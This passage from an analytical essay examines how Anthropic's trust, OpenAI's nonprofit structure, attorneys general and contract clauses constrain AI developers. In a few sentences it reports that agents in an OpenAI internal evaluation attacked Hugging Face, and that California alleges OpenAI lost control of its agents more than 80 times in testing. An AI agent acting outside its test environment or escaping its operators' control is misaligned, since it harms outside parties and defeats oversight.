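| Overall vote | 75% of general voting power | 85% of general voting power |
| Separate groups, all of which must agree | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

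Preferred stock is what Anthropic's investors bought before the listing, and Series A was an early round of it. The overall vote excluded the trust's own shares and all non-voting stock. The founders had a separate say only in the second route. If their holdings were as equal then as they were in September 2026, reaching 75 per cent required six of the seven founders, so any two could have blocked that route.

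Either route also required approval from 75 per cent of the directors, or four on a board of five, if it involved changing the charter. Once the trust had appointed three directors, at least two of them would have had to vote to remove the trust's power to appoint them, and the trustees could have dismissed any of the three who seemed likely to do so.

Critics of the failsafe have focused mostly on the stockholders. Fortune (2026) reported on a legal paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but objected that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The magazine called this power a kill switch. The need for directors' votes weakens this objection, at least as far as the charter is concerned.

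It may not protect the trust agreement, the separate document that governs the trustees, which Anthropic had not published. According to Morley and colleagues, the same procedures apply to the charter, this agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company. Without the text, outsiders could not check whether the board had to approve changes to all of them. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the agreement could leave the trustees without real power even if nobody intended this, because it is hard to design a body that can act against people with so much money at stake.

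Delaware law normally gives the holders of a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would damage that class's special rights. This would give the trust the veto that the failsafe was meant to bypass. Lawyers can avoid the problem, for instance by writing the conditions for losing a right into the share itself or by arranging for the share to pass to someone else. AI Lab Watch noticed a similar tension in the old charter, where one clause seemed to forbid Anthropic to disempower the trust while the Class T stock existed, but suspected this was a misreading.

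### Who chooses the directors after the listing

The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus. In the first, the trust elected a majority of the board and the founders had no special votes. A later draft added Class F, a single share that gave the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. The public version of 26 October set out five classes of shares.

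| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects the Class T directors, generally nothing else | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of matters | No |
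| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Each founder has one vote in the founders' company, Founder LLC, so any four can direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock. Issuing new shares does not dilute the Class F share. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98 per cent of their stock and still have a say. At the offer price, the remaining 2 per cent would be worth about $400 million.

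News reports differ on how the seven board seats are filled. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* both give the trust four seats. The Straits Times also reports that the other three go to Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a director still to be named. The Class F and Class A stockholders elect those three, and the founders have a majority of these votes.

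Ortutay gives a more detailed account, in which the trust freely chooses only three directors. It also nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The accounts are consistent if the seventh director counts as one of the trust's four but needs the committee's approval. In that case, the trust elects a majority of the board but can choose only a minority by itself.

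This matters most in a serious dispute. Suppose the trustees want the board to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. All seven directors vote, and a simple majority decides. If the three directors elected by the founders oppose the dismissal and the three whom the trust chose freely support it, the seventh director decides the outcome. The trustees can replace any of their three who wavers, but they need the committee's consent to replace the seventh. Leaving the seventh seat empty would not help them either, because a tie would keep Amodei in office.

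Because the trust can elect a majority of directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a *controlled company* and exempts it from the usual requirement of an independent nominating committee. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic uses this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. If Ortutay's account is correct, the trust's majority therefore lets Amodei, a founder, help decide who fills the seat that gives the trust that majority.

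The founders' special votes have no expiry date, but they can end if too few founders remain members of Founder LLC. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or giving cause for removal. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. When it ends, the company redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The Straits Times refers to founders "or their successors", so Class F might outlast the original seven if others can take their places.

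After the transition, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, so stockholders will no longer be able to replace all their directors in one year. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the prospectus provides for the possibility that Class T disappears or passes to somebody not committed to Anthropic's mission. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, which leave them wide discretion.

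### Counting the votes against the trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Whether he is right depends on the amendment clause in the charter adopted with the listing. The old method of overruling the trust by votes of separate groups of stockholders cannot still apply in its original form, because it counted preferred stock, which is not among the five current classes. The old overall vote is still a useful place to start.

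Suppose a change to the trust still needs 85 per cent of general votes. Four founders can deliver Class F's 50.1 per cent. They need another 34.9 points from Class A, which has 49.9, so holders of about 70 per cent of the Class A stock must vote with them. The seven founders own some of that stock themselves. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. If there are 10 billion Class A shares, an assumed figure, the founders hold 17 per cent of the class and need another 53 per cent from other holders.

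Under an 85 per cent rule, the founders and employees probably could not overrule the trust by themselves. Employees could supply the votes the founders lack only if they owned more than half of all Class A stock and voted almost as a bloc, which is unlikely in a company that has raised more than $140 billion from investors. Outside investors could not overrule the trust without the founders either, because Class A has fewer than half of the votes.

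Mowshowitz's claim makes more sense if the employees' Class E shares have a vote on changes to the trust. Class E has no economic value, votes on only a few matters and disappears together with Class F. Such a class would be useful if Anthropic wanted to require the founders to get employees' approval before changing the trust. The votes of four founders and a majority of Class E might then be enough for stockholder approval, even if the investors objected.

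Delaware law requires a board to approve any charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. If the old 75 per cent requirement also survived, six of the seven directors would have to agree, including at least two of the three whom the trust chooses freely. If a simple majority is enough, the founders' three directors and the seventh could approve the change even if all three of the trust's freely chosen directors objected.

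| Assumed rule | Votes needed from stockholders | Votes needed from directors |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of general votes and 75% of the board | Class F and about 70% of Class A | Six of seven |
| Class F, a majority of Class E and 75% of the board | Four founders and more than half of the Class E votes | Six of seven |
| Class F, a majority of Class E and a simple majority of the board | Four founders and more than half of the Class E votes | Four of seven |

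If the trust's own directors stay loyal to it, the founders and employees can overrule it only under the last rule, and even then they need the seventh director's support. A separate vote for Class T would stop them under any of the three rules, unless the charter or the trust agreement provides a way around it. Mowshowitz may be right about who has the stockholders' votes, but that alone does not determine whether the trust can be removed.

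The Class E vote would be a check in some circumstances, because employees who joined Anthropic for its mission might refuse to weaken the trust. But they work for the founders, and many own stock that would lose value in a long pause. If the founders said that the trustees had misjudged a danger and put the company at risk, the employees might well believe them.

### Whom the structure binds

Under this structure, outside investors who hold Class A shares will generally be unable to change the result of any stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote", according to the prospectus. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* notes that the arrangement also makes unwanted takeovers harder, and that Anthropic warns investors their interests may differ from those of the trust and the founders.

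Anthropic's main argument for this structure is that if the board delays a model and the share price falls, angry investors cannot vote in directors who will release it. The company says it has already given up some revenue, for example by limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities and by not building image and video generators. It also wants to keep some flexibility because nobody has run a company of this size this way before and the first design may have faults.

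Investors can still exert pressure without votes. They can sell their shares, which makes employees poorer and new capital more expensive. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with roughly $70 billion due within a year. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a private sale of shares brought in about $105 billion more. It could therefore afford a pause of several months. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because suppliers would still expect payment regardless of the trustees' views.

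The founders are bound much less. They cannot choose the trust's three directors and, unless the amendment clause is very favourable to them, they cannot remove the trust's power by themselves. But they elect three directors, probably control the committee that must approve the seventh, and can block anything that needs a majority of general votes. Together they also own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock, but each would still have about $4 billion of it left.

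Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees cannot control the everyday decisions of directors or managers, and that they may be unable to remove a majority of the board. He hopes that the questions a listed company must answer will do as much good as the formal structure. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

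The trustees have no written limit on training or release to cite. Their right to approve some Risk Reports comes from a policy that the board can rewrite. Neither the duty to balance interests nor the right to elect directors forbids Anthropic to train or release any particular model. An executive who released one over the trustees' objections might later lose his job, but he would not have broken any rule of the trust. The trustees have to decide for themselves when a danger is serious enough to act on, and they may come to share the founders' view that it would do no good for Anthropic to stop alone.

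The structure would bind the founders' successors more tightly than the founders themselves. Once Class F is gone, the trust will elect most of the board, and the next chief executive will have no founders' share to counter it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. But Class A stockholders would then hold all the general votes. If a supermajority of them can still change the trust, investors would regain the power that Class F had taken from them and could remove the trust more easily, just when it had the most influence over the board.

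## Charitable purpose and attorneys general at OpenAI

No member of the public can enforce the purpose of Anthropic's trust. OpenAI began with a structure that lets a state attorney general act for the public. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. The law treats the nonprofit as a charity, and a state attorney general can sue a charity's directors if they misuse its assets.

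### What a gift to a charity fixes

A charity owns the money people give it but may use it only for its charitable purpose. The directors of a hospital charity cannot vote to divide its endowment among themselves or spend it on a racecourse. If they amend the purpose, the assets the charity already holds generally stay dedicated to the old one. If the old purpose becomes impossible, the directors can redirect those assets to a similar purpose only with a court's approval.

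A charitable purpose differs from a promise that the promisor can withdraw, and from an ordinary contract, which the parties can agree to cancel. The people who may one day need a charitable hospital cannot sue to protect its endowment, and nobody can buy their consent to its misuse, so the law gives their claim to the attorney general. In OpenAI's case, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents "all of humanity" as beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also supervises OpenAI, because its law covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets there.

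California has used this power before. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* credits earlier attorneys general for the California Wellness Foundation, which the insurer Health Net endowed when it became a for-profit company. That conversion went ahead, and the public kept the value of the charity's assets. The precedent was therefore more useful to people who wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to get a fair price than to those who wanted it to keep control of the company.

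A charitable purpose is no better as a ceiling than a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests. Directors could cite the benefit of humanity to justify either delaying a dangerous model or releasing it, and courts usually accept either decision if the directors act honestly and with reasonable care. An attorney general has a much stronger case against directors who enrich themselves or sell the charity's assets for less than they are worth.

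### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, alleging that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board controlled the whole enterprise and had the legal power to dismiss him, and investors had no vote. But the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025) recounts that Altman was back five days later and that several of the directors who had opposed him left the board.

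Investors pressed for Altman's return over the first weekend. Microsoft, the largest of them, then offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis put at risk a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

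If the directors had held out, the charity would have kept the company's name, models and contracts, but it might have had almost no employees left. Charity law cannot make employees stay or stop another company from hiring them. An attorney general could not have helped much either, since the directors who gave way had not stolen or squandered anything.

The episode shows more about who controlled OpenAI than about whether a board can enforce a safety limit. The directors complained about Altman's candour and did not point to a dangerous model. They also explained so little that employees had few reasons to support them. A board that published alarming test results might keep more of its staff, though employees who stood to lose a lot of money would still have a reason to doubt the results.

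### From capped profits to ordinary shares

By 2019 OpenAI wanted more money than donors would give it, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The subsidiary's operating agreement also placed the mission above any obligation to make a profit.

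The cap limited how much anyone could gain by taking risks, though it did not limit how dangerous a model could be. An investor who had already reached the cap would gain nothing if OpenAI took further risks. The cap was so high that it would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, which was the case its founders had in mind.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold shares but no longer have control. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, describes the proposed nonprofit as a separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety. OpenAI said it needed a simpler structure to raise capital. The Japanese investor SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025. It could not vote to remove the nonprofit from control, but it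 could reduce its contribution if OpenAI had not changed its structure by the end of the year.

More than 50 organizations then petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to investigate. The San Francisco Foundation, one of the petition's leaders, published the text, which argues that Bonta could have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that the petitioners had serious misconceptions about its charitable focus.

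In May 2025, OpenAI withdrew its plan to end nonprofit control. Delaware attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by its attorney general, Jennings, and California's, Bonta. Both had been examining the restructuring, Jennings since October 2024. Public campaigning probably mattered too, but it would have been easier for the attorneys general than for campaigners to ask a court to protect the charity.

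The revised restructuring, which OpenAI called a recapitalisation, took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California Helped Clear Path* gives the initial stakes as 26 per cent for the Foundation and 27 per cent for Microsoft, with investors and employees holding the rest. The journalist Garrison Lovely stressed in his newsletter, Obsolete, that regulators had let the company end its profit caps.

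Replacing the cap on investors' returns with a 26 per cent stake for the nonprofit moved money away from the nonprofit in the extreme case that the cap was meant for. If every investor had reached the old cap and OpenAI then earned another $100 billion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received all of it. With its 26 per cent stake, it would receive $26 billion. If OpenAI has a more ordinary success that would have left investors below their caps, the new arrangement may give the nonprofit more than the old one. The nonprofit also has a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

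| Original limit | After October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the business | Survives, through special shares that the nonprofit's board may give up |
| The mission governs both bodies | Survives, in identical words |
| The mission comes before profit | Survives as a strict rule only on safety and security |
| Investors' returns have a cap | Gone |
| Profits above the cap go to the nonprofit | Gone, replaced by a stake that began at 26% |

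### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings issued a statement that she did not object to the recapitalisation, subject to conditions that her office summarised publicly. Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI, published as the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The two sets of terms overlap a good deal.

The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board has the strongest power. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models and can demand protective measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would permit the release. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

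The committee's chair, at first the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Only one other director of the nonprofit has to stay off the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to arrange this. Most of the nonprofit's directors can therefore also be directors of the company they supervise.

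Both documents let the committee stop a release when it sees fit, without saying when it must. They are less explicit about training and testing than about release. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal evaluation. The committee could presumably have demanded a safer test environment under its general authority over development, but only if it had known about the weakness beforehand.

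On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors may weigh a loss to stockholders against the danger. OpenAI's directors could still argue for a release on the grounds that the company needs the revenue to pursue its mission, or that a less careful developer would otherwise win the customers.

Delaware also expects the company to follow the principles in the OpenAI Charter, which the organization wrote in 2018, and California requires the company to publish it. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. That is one of the boldest limits any developer has proposed for itself, but its trigger is vague, and OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful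 enough. The memorandum describes the Charter as the principles the company will use but doesn't specify who would enforce this promise.

The other terms mostly help the states monitor OpenAI. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control or a new mission for the company. The notice does not count until it contains all the material facts, and Bonta's office can hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense. The company's senior staff must be available to meet with his office every quarter. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes.

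### Who can release OpenAI from the terms

The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. However, several of its terms allow OpenAI to change what they describe.

| Commitment | Who can change it | What the attorneys general receive |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of the company | The nonprofit's board, by giving up its special shares | 21 days' notice to California if this counts as a change of control, as it probably does |
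| The company's mission | The company, with the nonprofit's written approval | 21 days' notice to California |
| The safety committee's authority | Apparently the nonprofit's board | Advance notice to California |
| The contract giving the committee its approval right | The nonprofit and the company together | A prompt copy of material amendments, to California |
| The California memorandum | OpenAI and the attorney general together | A veto for California |

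The entry on control matters most, because OpenAI could end the memorandum's central arrangement without terminating the memorandum itself. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors through its Class N shares. The memorandum promises nonprofit control "so long as" the nonprofit holds those shares, and leaves its board to decide whether to give them up.

Suppose that in 2028 investors offer OpenAI a very large sum if the nonprofit gives up Class N. The board gives notice, and Bonta's successor has about three weeks to review the plan. He cannot veto it, because the memorandum gives him only a right to notice in this case. He can still ask a court to stop the board on the ground that the plan would betray the charity's purpose, and the memorandum reserves his rights. OpenAI would answer that the state had agreed in writing to leave the decision to the board.

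The company's certificate of incorporation contains the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions. The memorandum lists changes to the certificate that need the nonprofit's approval, but it does not name this rule. The rule may still be protected, because changes to the article on public benefit need approval and the rule might belong to that article. The nonprofit can also remove directors who try to weaken the rule, but none of these protections gives an outsider the final decision.

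The text on the committee's authority is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI promises that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt a release, but also promises to give notice before it materially changes the committee's authority. This could mean that OpenAI may change the committee's other powers but never remove that one, or that it may remove even that one if it gives notice. A judge of the San Francisco Superior Court would decide, whereas Anthropic's policy leaves such questions to one of the company's own employees. This makes self-serving interpretations riskier for OpenAI.

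The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. A judge might order OpenAI to comply, and Bonta could also bring a separate case under charity law. His agreement not to object to the recapitalisation depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so he might reopen the question if the company had misled him. Unwinding the deal would be drastic because investors have since put in many billions, and a court becomes less likely to order it the longer a state waits.

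### Musk's attempt to enforce the founding promises

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million through an intermediary before leaving its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, and later added Microsoft, arguing that they had turned a charity to their own profit. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

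American courts have traditionally been reluctant to let donors enforce the terms of gifts they have already made. A donor who kept a right to enforce those terms may have a claim, but otherwise enforcement is mostly left to the attorney general. Without this limit, a charity might face lawsuits from thousands of people with different ideas of its purpose. Some of them might want to harm it, which was a possible concern with Musk because he had founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

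Musk's suit would have been stronger if a state had joined it. Mathew (2025), in *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that California Attorney General Bonta's office did not see how the suit served the public interest. Delaware Attorney General Jennings did not join as a plaintiff either, but told the court in a brief that she was conducting her own investigation (Mealey's, *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*).

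Musk's claims nonetheless reached a jury, which suggests that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, thought a donor like him, whose money had gone through an intermediary, could at least try to enforce a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims.

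Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, and the jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred earlier. Musk said he did not understand the full extent of the change until 2023.

The outcome therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promises or how far a donor can enforce them, but it does show how hard private enforcement is when a charity changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of change may have little evidence, but waiting for clear evidence may mean missing the deadline to sue. Attorneys general have an advantage here, since California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a claim.

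Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal that IBTimes Australia describes as under way there is in xAI's separate trade secrets case. No appeals court appears to have ruled on the founding promises.

### The public offering and the lawsuit of November 2026

In May 2026, during the Musk trial, Economic Security Project announced that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition it belongs to, was asking Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The coalition wanted him to assess whether the Foundation was independent enough and was keeping its commitments.

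OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying that safety had to come first. On 1 December, EconoTimes reported that the IPO had been delayed to the first half of 2027, and that OpenAI was seeking less money at a lower valuation because investors had shown less interest than it expected (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay.

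Neither attorney general appears to have acted publicly on the offering. The memorandum requires notice of a sale of shares to the public only if the sale would also change who controls the company.

The attack on Hugging Face had much more effect. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month. The California Department of Justice linked it to a wider inquiry into security incidents at OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had also served a subpoena.

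Two weeks later, on 16 November, California sued. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told it the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI made misleading claims about the safety of its testing, and that the testing itself was a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

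OpenAI has replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. It points to the technical and independent reports it published and the safeguards it has added since July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California could have brought the two reported claims against a company that had never been a charity, because neither claim depends on OpenAI's charitable purpose or on the memorandum. The suit is good evidence that Bonta is willing to confront OpenAI, but weak evidence that OpenAI's charitable form led to the suit. It even names the Foundation as a defendant, alongside the company that the Foundation is supposed to supervise.

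The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI bodies, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company that hopes investors will value it at $1.25 trillion. The court could count many more violations if, for instance, it treated each misleading statement separately. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more to the company.

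The case also casts some doubt on how much the state can learn through the memorandum. The Vanguard's *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) repeats the complaint's allegation that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public material, its own blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the right to meet regularly with the company's senior staff did not remove the state's need for the power to compel answers.

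### A real enforcer, or a limit that OpenAI bargained down

OpenAI's reversal in May 2025 is the first evidence in favor of the charitable form. OpenAI wanted to free its business from nonprofit control, and an important investor could put financial pressure on it to do so, but it still had to drop the plan. The two attorneys general who stood in the way did not owe their jobs to OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees also have some independence, but if they failed in their duty, no public official would have an obvious claim against them.

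Critics can point out that, in return, OpenAI got to remove the cap on profits and narrow the rule that put the mission first, both of which had begun to make it harder to raise money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's remaining control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is the obvious counterexample, but he returned as chief executive within a week.

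The bargaining also shows that a public enforcer can have interests of its own. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI’s Promise to Stay in California Helped Clear the Path* (2025), Bonta was prepared to sue over the restructuring. OpenAI spent months stressing its importance to California's economy and hinted that it might leave if he blocked the plan. The mayor of San Francisco called to tell him how much the city wanted the company to stay. In the memorandum's first numbered term, OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters in California.

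That promise benefits Californians but does nothing for the rest of humanity, whom the charity is also supposed to serve. It resembles the payment that the guardian in the earlier example accepts for loosening a restriction. Bonta also obtained real concessions on safety, and he may have thought a settlement was better than an uncertain lawsuit. But people outside California had no part in deciding how much weight to give the location of a headquarters.

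Bonta later sued OpenAI despite its importance to California's economy, which suggests that local interests do not always prevent enforcement. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Delaware's separate authority adds some protection, since OpenAI cannot escape both states by moving its offices.

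Attorneys general have the most influence over a company when it needs something from them. In September 2025, while they were still reviewing the restructuring, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board about harm to children and urged it to "amplify safety", as Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* recounts. At that point they could still withhold their approval. Since October 2025, forcing a change has required them to investigate, sue and wait for a judge, which may take longer than developing the next model.

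On the evidence so far, OpenAI's charitable form has constrained who controls the company, though even there its board has a written way out. It has not committed OpenAI to any particular limit on its models. The safety committee can stop a release that the attorneys general would not hear about in time, but only if its members choose to, and the November 2023 board learned that a legal power is of little use when the staff will not accept its use.

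## Contract clauses with investors, partners and customers

A developer owes a contractual promise to the other party, whereas it does not owe a published safety policy to anyone in particular. If a developer agrees with a customer not to release a model before an outside audit and then releases it early, the customer can sue in its own name, without owning shares or persuading an attorney general to act.

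But the customer may be glad to have the model early and not want to sue. The two can also cancel the promise whenever both want to, as the government and the residents of the flood plain would. Even if the customer does sue, a court will usually award money rather than order the developer to keep its promise.

### What a court can order

Damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Suppose a developer breaks a contract with a customer by releasing a model early, which costs the customer $2 million and earns the developer $500 million. The developer can pay the $2 million and keep the rest. The court ignores the risk to everyone else, because they are not parties to the contract. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a contractual duty is only a prediction that you will have to pay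 damages if you don't perform.

The parties could try to write a larger sum into the contract, say $1 billion. American courts enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty. A customer that stood to lose $2 million would have trouble defending a figure 500 times as large. This rule limits how expensive a contract can make a broken safety promise.

A court can also order a party to perform, but it normally does so only if money would be a poor substitute. Judges are more willing to forbid an act than to compel one. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court could not make the soprano Johanna Wagner sing at Benjamin Lumley's theatre, but it did forbid her to sing at a rival's, because she had promised not to. A ceiling on an AI model is a promise not to do something, so it suits this remedy. A developer that defied the order would be in contempt,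 and the judge could keep fining it until it complied. But the customer would have to hear of the release in time, and the customer could still accept a payment to drop the case.

A contract can give rights to people who never signed it. In *Lawrence v. Fox*, an 1859 New York case, Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised Holly that he would pay that sum to Lawrence, Holly's creditor. When Fox didn't pay, Lawrence sued him and won, although Fox had promised him nothing directly. The right belongs only to people whom the parties intended to benefit. Someone who lives near a data centre could not enforce the safety terms in a contract about it just because those terms would have made the neighbourhood safer.

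A developer and an investor could use this rule to make a limit harder for themselves to drop, by naming a safety organization as a beneficiary and giving it the right to seek an injunction. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of the law that many courts follow, the original parties lose the power to change a beneficiary's rights once the beneficiary has sued on the promise, relied on it or accepted it at their request. They would then need the organization's consent to drop the limit. No major developer is publicly known to have signed such a term.

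### The clause on artificial general intelligence

The best-known limit in a contract between an AI developer and an investor excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology. The two companies have since deleted it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) gives the contract's definition of AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The board of OpenAI's nonprofit decided whether a system met that definition. If the board found that one did, Microsoft would lose its rights to that system and its successors.

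The clause limited who could exploit AGI commercially, so that the charity would not have sold its most powerful technology before that technology existed. It never stopped OpenAI from building or releasing AGI.

OpenAI had an incentive to declare that it had built AGI, because doing so could free it from Microsoft, its largest partner. Microsoft had an incentive to dispute the claim. This differs from the position of a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold, which has an incentive to deny that the model has crossed it. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a further test, under which a system would count as AGI only if it could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to check than how a machine compares with human workers, but they measure commercial success, and a model could be very capable or very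 dangerous without earning close to that amount.

The companies renegotiated the clause in October 2025, at the time of OpenAI's recapitalisation. From then on, a panel of independent experts had to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI before then. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

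The panel was a better judge than either company, but the companies introduced it just as they removed most of what depended on its decision. For several years, Microsoft would keep access to the models themselves whatever the panel decided.

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed the clause altogether, after an unrelated dispute over whether OpenAI could sell its products through Amazon's cloud. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft thought such sales might violate their contract, and The Irish Times adds that Microsoft was considering legal action. Under the settlement, OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* confirms that OpenAI's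 payments to Microsoft will continue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

| Period | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 2025 | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Rights to AGI and later technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Its share of revenue and, before 2030, its access to research methods |
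| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a Brazilian report, says OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce whether it has reached AGI. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

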